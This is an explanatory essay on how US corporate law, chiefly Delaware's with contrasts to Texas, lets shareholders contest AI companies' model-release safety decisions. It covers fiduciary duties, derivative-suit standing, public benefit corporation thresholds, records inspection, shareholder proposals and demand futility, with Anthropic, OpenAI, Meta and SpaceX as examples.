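# Board Independence and Outside Challenges to AI Lab Safety Decisions

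## How a safety decision becomes a legal dispute

An AI company makes a safety decision when a powerful model's risks drive its choice to release the model, hold it back, restrict what users can do with it, or keep training it. In the United States, the company's directors and managers make most of these decisions, and corporate law gives other people few ways to contest them. Shareholders have the best-developed rights, while employees, state attorneys general and members of the public usually have to rely on other bodies of law. A challenge's prospects depend heavily on whether the directors who would weigh it have a personal stake in the outcome or close ties to someone who does.

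### Who decides on a release

A release decision usually starts with staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, testing whether the model can do dangerous things, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, which lists the safeguards the company promises to have in place before it releases a model with a given ability. Management then recommends a release, more safeguards or a delay. At some companies, a committee of directors also reviews the recommendation. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to its nonprofit's board, can halt a release.

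Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* covers the release of Claude Opus 4 under it in May 2025. Evaluators had found that the model might help novices build bioweapons, so Anthropic released it under a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3. But in 2023 the company had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before it trained an ASL-3 model, and to work out which test results would show that ASL-4 was close. The framework in force when Opus 4 was released had broad ASL-4 thresholds and no such warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

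A critic could fairly call that moving the goalposts, but it gives a shareholder no lawsuit by itself. A safety framework is normally a company policy, and the people who adopt a policy can amend it. A judge would want to know which legal duty the change breached and who lost by it. (A false public statement about the framework is a different matter, mostly for securities and consumer law.)

Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors either manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Shareholders usually elect the directors, while officers, such as the chief executive, run the company day to day. A board can therefore leave release decisions to its officers or keep the final decision for itself. It can also delegate that power to a committee of one or more directors, which may use almost all of the board's authority except over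 bylaws and matters that need a shareholder vote. Whether a "safety committee" can stop a release or only give advice depends on the resolution or bylaw that sets its powers, not its name. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI* (2026).

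Shareholders get no vote on releases. They elect directors and approve some major transactions, but they do not run the business.

### What directors owe, and when courts defer to them

*The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, describes two fiduciary duties, the duties of someone who manages another's affairs, that directors and officers owe the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. They need to read only what is material, but they should read it critically. Courts consider how much time the directors had, what they reviewed and whether they took expert advice, and find a breach only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. It also bars them from breaking the law to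 make a profit and requires them to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for complying with applicable laws.

Courts start from the business judgment rule, a presumption in the board's favour. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest, took due care and acted in good faith, a judge will not second-guess their decision, even if it turned out badly. A disastrous release therefore does not by itself prove that the directors breached their duties. A board that read the testers' warnings, questioned the safety team, heard the case for waiting and released the model anyway has made a business judgment, which the rule protects even if the decision was terrible. A board that knew the tests existed and never asked for the results is in a weaker legal position. Hiding the results from a regulator entitled to them is not a business judgment, so the rule does not protect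 directors who do it.

Section 141(e) also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and board committees, or from outside experts chosen with reasonable care. Directors who trust the safety team's report are generally protected even if the team's tests missed something, but they would have difficulty claiming good faith if they knew the report left out the worst result.

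The rule also protects cautious boards, which some investors may think too slow. Anthropic warns prospective shareholders in its stock-market filing that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A shareholder who sued over a delayed model would face the same presumption as one who sued over a hasty release.

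Once a conflicted majority has approved a deal with insiders, the directors may have to prove that the deal was entirely fair to the company. In March 2025, Delaware's Senate Bill 21 made that burden easier to avoid by widening the protection for deals that disinterested directors or shareholders approve. The state's Supreme Court upheld the changes on February 27, 2026, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). Few model releases are deals with an insider, though. A chief executive who holds a lot of company stock gains from a successful launch, but so does every other shareholder.

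A director proven to have breached the duty of care may still owe no damages. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, that directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting. The legislature responded with section 102(b)(7), which lets a company include an exculpation clause in its charter, or founding document, that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. According to H2O's *DGCL § 102(b)(7) Exculpation* (2024), part of an open-access law casebook, most public companies have such a clause, and disputes have shifted to the duty of loyalty as a result. Charters are public records, and a contributor to the online forum LessWrong got Anthropic's from the state and wrote about it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

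Under the Delaware Code, the clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or an improper personal benefit. Since August 2022 companies have been able to extend it to senior officers, but not for claims brought by the company or on its behalf. The clause stops only damages, so a court can still issue an injunction, an order to do or not do something, as The National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* points out.

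These limits treat outside directors and officers differently when both are careless about a release. Suppose a chief executive skims the test results and recommends a launch, and the board approves it after an equally careless look. If the company has the usual clause, the outside directors owe no damages for their carelessness, but the chief executive, as an officer, can still owe damages to the company. The claim belongs to the company, however, and the directors who approved the launch normally decide whether it sues.

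### Whose claim it is

In a direct suit, shareholders sue over a wrong to themselves. In a derivative suit, a shareholder brings the company's own claim, usually against its directors or officers. Delaware courts tell the two apart by asking who suffered the harm, the company or the shareholders individually, and who would receive the money or other remedy. The Delaware Supreme Court set this test in *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jennette, Inc.* (2004).

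If a board merges an AI company into a rival without the shareholder vote that the law requires, the shareholders have a direct claim, even if the merger leaves the company better off. They lost their vote, and they would benefit from an order to hold one.

Suppose a company releases a model over its own testers' objections. Criminals use the model, customers leave, and the company pays two billion dollars in settlements. Every shareholder's stock falls, but only because the company lost money, so a shareholder's claim is derivative and any recovery goes to the company.

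Meta, a large developer of AI models, has faced both kinds of suit. In October 2026 pension funds and other shareholders sued its directors and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, over a plan to issue non-voting shares. *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* (Rutz, 2026) describes the case as a proposed class action, the usual form for shareholders who sue in their own right. The plan would let Zuckerberg, who has about 61% of the votes, sell stock without losing control. The investors allege that the directors gave in to undue pressure from him, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. Meta has agreed not to issue the shares before the trial, scheduled for April 19, 2027.

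In the derivative case, shareholders accused Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta leaders of failing to oversee the company while it repeatedly broke privacy rules, which cost it billions in fines and legal bills. They sought $8 billion. The defendants settled for $190 million, payable to Meta, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in November 2025. Directors' liability insurance covered the payment. About 30% was to go to the lawyers, along with $4.8 million in expenses, which leaves Meta roughly $128 million. Meta's board also agreed to change its rules on insider trading and on protecting whistleblowers. Of the existing cases, this is probably the most similar in structure to a suit over a reckless model release.

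The line between direct and derivative claims is less clear than the examples suggest. Since 2021, Delaware has treated a claim that a company sold shares too cheaply to a controlling shareholder as derivative only, because the company was underpaid, according to the law firm Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Two Opinions Simplifying Delaware Law on Derivative Claims* (2021). This is so even though the sale shrinks the other shareholders' voting power, which looks like a personal loss. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), by contrast, the court accepted as direct a shareholder's claim that the board had given up its authority through an executive's employment contract. The shareholder asked only for a ruling that the contract was invalid. By analogy, a shareholder might bring a direct suit claiming that a board had signed away its power over releases, but it would be hard to win. The claim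 in *Grimes* failed because an informed decision to delegate is itself a business judgment.

### The questions a challenge must pass

The company with the two-billion-dollar loss shows how a shareholder's case proceeds. A court considers these questions roughly in order, and the case ends if the answer to the first or third is no.

1. May this person sue? In a derivative suit the plaintiff must have held stock at the time of the wrong, under section 327 of the Delaware Code, and must keep it throughout the litigation. Delaware sets no minimum holding, so one share is enough. Someone who bought shares after the release in order to sue over it has no standing.
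2. Must the shareholder first ask the board to act? In a direct suit, no. In a derivative suit the shareholder must make a demand on the board, unless at least half of the directors could not judge it impartially.
3. Is there a valid claim? The complaint needs specific facts that overcome the business judgment rule. If the charter has an exculpation clause and the plaintiff wants damages from directors, carelessness will not do, and the facts must point to disloyalty or bad faith.
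4. What can the court order? It can award damages, declare an act invalid or issue an injunction.

Most suits over a safety decision would probably fail on the second or third question, long before a judge heard evidence on whether the model was dangerous. Even a suit that got further might not produce a useful remedy. Delaware judges do block board decisions. *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* (Rutz, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, stopped a stock restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of the internet company Cloudflare. A court could in theory block a model release too, but an injunction would be of little use unless it came before the launch, when outside shareholders seldom know what the tests found. Damages come later, and in a derivative suit they go to the company rather than to anyone the model hurt.

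Employees and members of the public usually cannot challenge a board's safety decision in court. An employee who owns shares can sue as a shareholder, but one without shares who thinks a release is dangerous has to rely on whistleblower and employment law. People injured by a model can sue for their own injuries or urge a state attorney general to act. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh the interests of people the company affects, but those people have no right to sue over how the directors do so.

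### Which state's rules apply

American companies choose which state to incorporate in, and that state's law governs relations among directors, officers and shareholders, wherever the company has its offices. Every state puts a board in charge, but the rules on suing directors differ. Delaware's rules matter most because 67.7% of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, according to the state's *Facts and Myths*.

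Most of the leading American AI developers are Delaware corporations. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation, is also incorporated in Delaware, though both OpenAI entities operate from California. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta are Delaware corporations too.

The exception is xAI, the developer of the Grok models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought it on February 2, 2026, and sold shares to the public that June. SpaceX left Delaware in 2024, and its *S-1/A* (2026), the registration statement for the share sale, describes it as a Texas corporation. Its bylaws bar any shareholder with less than 3% of the stock from bringing a derivative suit (Fortune, 2026). Texas has allowed such thresholds since 2025, and The Texas Lawbook notes that a 3% stake in SpaceX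 is worth billions of dollars. The same Texas law lets companies limit shareholders' access to records and raises the pleading standard for claims against directors. Texas also hasn't adopted Delaware's exact standards on directors' duty to monitor risks, although The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' and officers' liability, argues that the underlying principle applies there too.

The owner of a single Alphabet share can at least file a derivative complaint about a release of Google's Gemini models, but a pension fund with a billion dollars of SpaceX stock could not file one over Grok.

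## What shareholders can do: vote, inspect records and sue

To have standing, the right to bring a particular suit, in a derivative case, a person must have owned stock at the time of the wrong and must keep it until the suit ends. Many people with a strong interest in a model release fail one of these conditions or never owned stock.

### Who has standing

H2O's *DGCL § 327* explains that the timing condition exists to stop people from buying stock in order to sue. The Delaware Code's *Suits Against Corporations, Directors, Officers or Stockholders* makes an exception for heirs, who can sue over wrongs that happened before they inherited their stock.

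Courts apply the condition strictly. Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Contemporaneous Ownership Requirement* describes an investor who had held stock through one company since 1999 and moved it to another in March 2015. Although the same person was behind both companies, the court dismissed every claim about conduct before the move. Likewise, an investor who first bought Anthropic stock in the November 2026 share offering can't bring a derivative suit over the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

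Courts created the requirement to keep the stock. It matters most after a merger, which usually swaps or cancels the plaintiff's shares. Shareholders of the investment bank Merrill Lynch were suing on its behalf when Bank of America bought it, and they had to recast their cases as "double derivative" suits, in which a shareholder of the parent company sues on behalf of the subsidiary. In *Lambrecht v. O'Neal* (2010), the Delaware Supreme Court did not require the plaintiffs to have owned Bank of America stock when Merrill lost the money. Someone who held xAI stock before SpaceX bought the company would probably have to sue over an early Grok release as a SpaceX shareholder, and would then need 3% of SpaceX.

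Option holders have a right to buy shares but don't yet own them, so they have no standing until they exercise their options. This excludes many employees of AI companies. An engineer who exercises options a month after a release still can't bring a derivative suit over that release.

Customers, people a model has injured and members of the public are also excluded if they own no stock. Courts let shareholders sue on the company's behalf because directors who have done wrong are unlikely to sue themselves, but courts have been reluctant to let anyone else do so. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director bring a derivative suit, since shareholders could already bring one. A director who loses a vote on a release therefore can't sue the other directors on the company's behalf without also owning stock.

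### The higher threshold at public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Under section 367, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, shareholders can sue to enforce this duty only if they own "at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares" when they file. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Investors can pool their holdings to qualify.

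Listing cut the stake needed to sue Anthropic under section 367 from 2% of the company, about $22 billion at the IPO price, to $2 million. At $83 a share (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), $2 million is 24,097 shares. The $22 billion figure is based on a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, reported in Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. The $1.5 trillion valuation in the headlines also includes stock options and restricted stock, but section 367 counts only outstanding shares. Even a co-founder might not have been able to sue alone under the 2% test. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven expected to keep a stake worth more than $18 billion at the top of the original price range, at which 2% of the company would have been worth nearly $21 billion.

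The number of shares needed to sue depends on the stock price, because the $2 million test uses market value on the filing date. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports a closing price of $88.91 on November 20, which lowers the number to about 22,500. If a disastrous release cut the stock to half its offer price, plaintiffs would need about 48,200 shares, so the requirement would rise when shareholders had the most reason to sue.

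Plaintiffs in a derivative suit must also satisfy section 327, which requires them to have owned stock at the time of the wrong but sets no minimum amount. Read literally, the two sections would let someone who held one Anthropic share at the time of a release buy the other 24,096 afterwards and sue. A judge might object because this comes close to buying a lawsuit.

The Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative suits. The current version covers every type of action to enforce the balancing duty, so a shareholder can't avoid the ownership threshold by framing the suit as direct. It doesn't cover other claims. A shareholder who accuses Anthropic's directors of ignoring safety warnings in bad faith would bring an oversight claim, and one share should be enough for that. The directors would probably argue that the complaint is really a balancing claim. It is hard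 to predict where a court would separate the two, because there are very few cases on public benefit corporations, as the broadcaster CNA notes.

OpenAI Group has no listed shares, so only the 2% test applies to it, which means a stake of $2 billion for every $100 billion the company is worth. Listing would reduce the requirement to $2 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company delayed its share sale to address safety concerns, according to Business Today. Head Topics reports that the listing could come as early as 2027. Because the threshold is measured when the suit is filed, an early investor could wait for the listing and then sue over an older release, within the usual three-year time limit. People who first buy in the public offering could bring derivative suits only over later decisions.

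OpenAI's charter may also offer a way around section 367. CNA reports that the charter requires the board to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security matters. A shareholder could argue that section 367 doesn't cover a suit to enforce that clause because the clause involves no balancing, so owning a single share would be enough even now. No court appears to have ruled on this.

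### Texas thresholds and SpaceX's dispute rules

Delaware's threshold applies to one kind of claim at one kind of company, whereas SpaceX's 3% threshold covers every derivative suit. According to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026), 3% is the highest threshold that Texas's Senate Bill 29 allows. SpaceX valued a 3% stake at about $53 billion at the offering price.

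SpaceX shareholders can pool their stock to reach the 3% needed to sue, but they would need an extraordinary coalition. Using an earlier estimate of $45 billion for a 3% stake, Fortune concluded that Elon Musk was probably the only person who owned enough to sue. Musk, who runs the company and controls most of its votes, would also be a likely defendant. SpaceX told investors that courts might reject the 3% rule, although a federal district court had enforced a similar one at another Texas corporation.

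Plaintiffs who reached 3% would still have to prove with specific facts that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. SpaceX can also ask a court to rule early on whether the directors reviewing a derivative claim are independent and disinterested. Anyone challenging those directors after the ruling would need new facts.

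SpaceX's bylaws also control where shareholders can bring a dispute. Before the listing, Intelligize's *SpaceX Goes Where No Issuer Has Gone Before* cited a Reuters report that the company would send any dispute to private arbitration. Such clauses had become possible in September 2025, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, said it would no longer block share offerings because of them. In the registration statement, however, arbitration is only a fallback:

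1. Cases start in the Texas Business Court, a specialist state court.
2. If a shareholder sues elsewhere and that court finally refuses to transfer the case, it goes to arbitration.
3. If a court finally rules that the dispute can't go to arbitration either, the federal court in Houston hears it.
4. If the Houston court lacks jurisdiction, the state courts of Harris County take it.

The ban on class actions probably matters more to ordinary investors than the choice of forum. It applies in court as well as in arbitration (Consumer Finance Monitor, *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer*, 2026), and shareholders also give up their right to a jury. If SpaceX exaggerated how thoroughly it had tested a Grok model and the stock fell when the truth came out, an investor who lost $3,000 would have to sue alone, and the legal costs would almost certainly exceed the loss. SpaceX acknowledges that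 costs could exceed losses in smaller cases. It also maintains that the Texas court can hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act, although that law gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction, and admits that its theory is untested.

The dispute rules still allow derivative suits, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* notes, but the 3% bylaw applies to them.

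### Inspecting the company's records

Shareholders with standing to sue still need facts about a model release, and those are mostly inside the company. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives shareholders a right to inspect certain records before they sue. Owning one share is enough, even at a public benefit corporation. The amended text, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires shareholders to make a written demand under oath that describes their purpose and the records they want to inspect. If the company refuses or doesn't answer within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

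Courts enforce these formalities. A shareholder who sues even slightly before the five days are up can lose, even if the request has merit, according to McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements*.

The demand must have a proper purpose, which the statute defines as one "reasonably related to a stockholder's interest as a stockholder". Investigating possible wrongdoing by directors qualifies if the shareholder shows a credible basis for suspecting it. Curiosity about how a model works and a wish to help a competitor do not qualify. Delaware judges have also refused inspection to people whose only aim was to bring a derivative suit for which they lacked standing. A holder of ten Anthropic shares who wants to look into the balancing duty would therefore be wise to give another reason as well, such as deciding how to vote.

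*Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) calls the proper-purpose test a low bar, and a later case may have lowered it further. On March 25, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled 3-2 against the media company Paramount, according to Rosenello and Brown's *The Delaware Supreme Court Issues a 3-2 Split Decision*. The majority accepted evidence that emerged after the shareholder's demand, but only in exceptional circumstances. It also accepted "sufficiently reliable hearsay", according to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026). Press reports that quote unnamed employees are hearsay, and they are often the only public evidence that a company rushed its safety tests.

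Senate Bill 21, the March 2025 law that also widened protection for insider deals, narrowed what a shareholder can get after passing that test. It applies to every demand made after February 17, 2025, according to Plural Policy (2025), a site that tracks legislation. "Books and records" now has a fixed definition:

- the charter, the bylaws and certain agreements between the company and its shareholders
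- the last three years of shareholder-meeting minutes, communications to shareholders and annual financial statements
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of action they took
- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with action it took
- the questionnaires in which directors and officers disclose ties that might affect their independence

Before the change, courts could order a company to hand over emails if the formal board records weren't enough for the shareholder's purpose, as the law firm Perkins Coie (2025) explains. Emails were always the exception, so the loss is easy to overstate. The law firm Morris James (2026) makes this point in discussing a December 2025 case about the advertising company The Trade Desk, which the court decided under the old law. But safety decisions depend heavily on what staff tell executives before anything reaches the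 board, so access to emails would have mattered more in disputes about them than in most others.

Suppose a company's evaluators wrote a 90-page report on a model's ability to help build biological weapons, management gave the directors a summary, and the board approved the model's release. A shareholder with a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing could expect roughly the following.

| Record | Could the shareholder get it? |
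|---|---|
| Minutes of the meeting that approved the release | Yes |
| The summary the directors received before they voted | Yes, though the company may black out unrelated parts |
| Directors' independence questionnaires | Yes, if they relate to the stated purpose |
| Slides from a safety briefing after which the board took no action | Doubtful, because the definition covers materials connected with board action |
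| The 90-page report, if only management saw it | Only under a narrow exception |
| Messages between safety staff and executives | Only under the same exception, and with more difficulty |

To use the exception, a shareholder must show a compelling need, identify specific records, and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary and essential to the purpose. A&O Shearman's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* reports that the Delaware Court of Chancery took a compelling need to mean that the records are pivotal and that the standard ones can't replace them. The court ordered the company to produce nearly all the records the shareholder wanted, but the company had not taken part in the case. The court explained that a company's absence makes it harder for judges to decide whether a shareholder has met the new tests. The ruling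 is probably a weak guide to cases in which the company defends itself.

By contrast, Yingjun Mu, a shareholder of GenScript Corporation, lost a contested case over access to its records. Mu filed in May 2025 and went to trial that December. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Final Post-Trial Order* states that Mu showed no compelling need for anything beyond the standard list of records. The judge also held that Mu's separate full lawsuit made the inspection moot, so a shareholder should finish inspecting before suing. The case took six and a half months to reach trial, longer than the gap between many model releases.

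The shareholder in the biological-weapons example would have the best chance of getting the full report if the minutes named it. The request would then be narrow, covering one identified document that the board discussed but never received, and only that document would show what the summary left out. If the minutes never mention the report, the shareholder may not learn that it exists. The minutes would still be useful if they showed that the board approved the release without discussing dangerous capabilities, because the board would then have little evidence that it had monitored them.

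A company's structure can also keep shareholders from getting records. Section 220 covers some records of subsidiaries but not those of a parent, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group. A shareholder of OpenAI Group probably couldn't demand the committee's minutes unless OpenAI Group's own board had received them for a decision. If OpenAI Group didn't use independence questionnaires, a court could order a substitute only through the narrow exception, whereas it can order one from a listed company without using that exception.

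Shareholders also cannot freely publish the records they obtain. A company may insist on confidentiality and may require that any later complaint incorporate all the records it produced. The judge can then read the full minutes, not just the damaging lines a plaintiff quotes. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, this should help companies get oversight claims dismissed.

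Even so, requesting board records can be worthwhile. The law firm Fox Rothschild summarises a case in which the Court of Chancery ordered the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen to produce board-level documents about investigations into its opioid sales. A pension fund asking what directors knew about a model's dangers would be making a similar request. A director has much wider access and can examine any corporate record, including the 90-page report, for a purpose related to the job, but can't bring the derivative suit.

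### Votes and shareholder proposals

Shareholders can also press a company by submitting proposals for a vote at its annual meeting. Federal rules have long required listed companies to include qualifying proposals in their voting materials. Proposals about AI typically ask the board to report on a risk, explain how it oversees safety or bring in outside reviewers. They rarely try to stop a particular release, partly because a company can usually exclude proposals that interfere with its ordinary business.

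Most shareholder proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore even those that pass. Shareholders of Delaware companies can also propose binding changes to the bylaws, within limits. In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that shareholders' bylaws can set procedures for the board. But it rejected a bylaw that would have made directors spend company money even when their fiduciary duties required them not to. By that reasoning, shareholders could probably require a safety committee to meet before each release, but they probably couldn't forbid the board to release a certain kind of model.

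At most of the leading AI companies with listed shares, a few insiders can decide shareholder votes. Zuckerberg holds 61% of the votes at Meta and can defeat any proposal. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Alphabet's founders, hold about half of its votes. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, and Zinner notes that the ordinary shares together have the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, but those shares have no vote on general matters. According to The Standard, the founders' power extends to shareholder proposals generally.

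Founders' voting power makes raw results misleading. If a proposal at Meta won 20% of all votes despite Zuckerberg's opposition, it would have won about half of the other shareholders' votes. At Anthropic, a proposal that the founders opposed could win half of the ordinary votes but only 25% of the total.

A proposal can do some good without passing. The board normally has to answer it in writing, and companies sometimes agree to disclose more if the shareholder withdraws it. It also creates a record that the directors were warned, which could help a later plaintiff, though it wouldn't prove that the warning was right or that the directors acted in bad faith. Meta resisted for years when activists tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, The Straits Times reports, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. The activists never had the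 votes to force a change, and nothing suggests that their proposals caused the settlement.

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, section 366 of the Delaware Code requires it to report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The section expressly allows bylaws that make the report more frequent or public, or that require a third-party standard. A shareholder could propose a bylaw requiring a yearly public report measured against an outside safety standard. The founders could vote it down, but they would have to do so openly, which could be awkward for a company that describes its mission as responsible AI.

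SpaceX shareholders would struggle to bring a proposal. The company's bylaws require a proposer, or a group, to hold 3% of the voting shares for at least six months before the meeting and to solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. SpaceX valued that stake at about $53 billion, and it expects someone to challenge the Texas law behind the rule.

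## When a shareholder may bypass the board

Even a shareholder who has standing and has obtained the board's minutes must either demand that the board sue or show that a demand would be futile before taking the company's claim to court. The claim belongs to the company, and the board manages the company's property. Montgomery-Reeves (2021), in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, traces this to the board's power under section 141 to run the business, which includes deciding whether to sue, even when the possible defendants are the company's own directors.

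### What a shareholder gives up by making a demand

A shareholder who makes a demand asks the board to bring the company's claim. If the complaint needs investigation, the board often forms a temporary committee to investigate and advise it, according to Business Law Today's *The Demand Review Committee*. The board can then sue, address the problem another way, or refuse the demand.

A shareholder who makes a demand concedes that most of the directors can judge it impartially, which makes a refusal harder to challenge. Open Casebook's *Spiegel v. Buntrock* explains that the business judgment rule protects a refusal as it does any other business decision. To go on, the shareholder must plead specific facts showing that the refusal was wrongful, for instance because the directors acted in bad faith or made no reasonable effort to inform themselves. In the case itself, a shareholder of Waste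 Management accused its executives of improperly acquiring stock in another company, ChemLawn. Holland (1990), deciding *Spiegel v. Buntrock* for the Delaware Supreme Court, upheld the dismissal of the suit.

In *Grimes v. Donald*, a 1996 case about an executive's employment contract, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a shareholder whose demand has failed can't then switch to another legal theory to plead that demand was futile for the same claim. The shareholder can still argue that the board wrongfully refused the demand, or make a new demand that doesn't repeat the old one.

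Suppose a pension fund asks an AI company's board to sue the chief executive for keeping a bad test report from the directors. The board hires outside lawyers, who interview the safety team and advise against suing, and the directors follow the advice. The fund then has almost no way to pursue the claim, even if a different board would have sued. If the directors had refused the next morning without asking to see the report, the fund would have a much better case. It could use section 220 to request the minutes of the meeting at which they refused.

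A shareholder can also make a demand by accident. Morris James' *Chancery Finds Request for “Corrective Action” to be a Litigation Demand* describes a 2019 case in which a shareholder's letter suggested corrective action but said it was not a demand. The court treated it as one anyway and dismissed the suit that followed. A shareholder who writes to a board to complain about a model release could therefore make a demand unintentionally by asking it to act against someone.

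Open Casebook's *Aronson v. Lewis* observes that serious plaintiffs never make a formal demand, because directors are unlikely to agree to sue themselves. They sue first and argue that a demand would have been futile.

### From Aronson to Zuckerberg

The Delaware Supreme Court set out its first full test of futility in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984). Leo Fink, who was 75 and owned 47% of a parking company called Meyers, had received a contract worth $150,000 a year plus a share of profits, followed by consulting fees for life. The company also lent him $225,000 without interest. Harry Lewis, a shareholder, sued without making a demand on the board. He argued that a demand would be futile because every director had approved or gone along with the deals, Fink had picked every director, and the directors would have to sue themselves.

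The court found these reasons insufficient, though it let Lewis amend the complaint. If approving a decision and being named as a defendant were enough, any shareholder could bypass any board by suing all of its members. Under *Aronson*, a plaintiff had to plead specific facts that raised a reasonable doubt that the directors were disinterested and independent or that the challenged decision was a valid business judgment.

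*Aronson* worked best when the directors who had made the challenged decision were still on the board. In *Rales v. Blasband* (1993), the same court adopted a test for other situations, such as when new directors had replaced most of the old ones. Under this test, judges asked whether the board in office when the suit began could respond impartially to a demand. After *Rales*, courts first had to decide which test applied.

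The Delaware Supreme Court merged the two tests in a case about Facebook, now Meta. In 2016 Facebook's board approved a plan for non-voting stock much like the one that Meta's shareholders challenged in October 2026. More than three-quarters of the minority shareholders voted against the 2016 plan. While a committee of directors was negotiating the terms, one of its members, Marc Andreessen, texted Zuckerberg during a call about which arguments were working. Shareholders brought a class action, and Facebook dropped the plan about a week before trial. The company had spent $21.8 million on its defence and paid the plaintiffs' lawyers $68.7 million. A pension fund then brought a derivative suit to make Zuckerberg and five other directors repay those costs.

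By then the board had nine members. Only six had been directors at the time of the vote, and one of those had abstained. *Aronson* did not cover directors who had abstained or joined after the vote, so in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021) the Delaware Supreme Court adopted a single test for every case.

### The three questions and the count

Courts now ask three questions about each director:

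1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

One "yes" answer is enough to count a director as unable to consider the demand. If at least half of the directors are unable to do so, the shareholder can sue without making a demand. That means four directors on a board of seven or eight, or five on a board of nine. The reasons can differ from director to director, but a director with several conflicts still counts only once.

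The relevant board is the one in office when the shareholder first files the suit, so changes in membership matter. Suppose an AI company releases a model against its testers' advice, the model helps criminals, and a shareholder sues a year later. The board has seven members by then, and those seven are the relevant directors.

| Director | What the complaint states | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sold $40 million of stock before the test results became public | Yes, on the first question |
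| Chief technology officer | Reports to the chief executive and lives on the salary | Yes, on the third |
| Head of the safety committee | Knowingly hid the results from a regulator entitled to them | Yes, on the second |
| Venture investor | Approved the release without reading the test report | No, if the charter exculpates carelessness |
| Former executive | Is "a friend" of the chief executive | No, without details of the friendship |
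| Professor | Approved the release after a full briefing | No |
| New director | Joined six months after the release | No |

Three of the seven directors have a serious conflict, one fewer than the shareholder needs. Details showing that the friendship was unusually close might add a fourth. Three might also have been enough if the professor had resigned before the suit and nobody had filled the seat, because they would then be half of a board of six.

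A shareholder who persuades the judge to excuse demand may still not get a trial. The board can appoint a special litigation committee of directors to investigate the suit and ask the court to end it.

### Why carelessness doesn't count

*Aronson* was a sensible test in 1984 because directors could then be personally liable for carelessness. If a plaintiff showed that a decision wasn't a valid business judgment, the directors who made it were in real danger of paying damages, and few people in that position can calmly decide whether the company should sue them.

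Exculpation clauses removed most of the danger that careless directors would have to pay damages. Until 2015, those directors could still face a long lawsuit while the court worked out whether the clause protected them. That year, in *In re Cornerstone Therapeutics*, the Delaware Supreme Court required courts to dismiss damages claims against exculpated directors at the start unless the plaintiff has pleaded disloyalty or bad faith. The court reasoned in *Zuckerberg* that a director who risks neither damages nor a long lawsuit has no strong personal reason to reject a shareholder's demand to sue.

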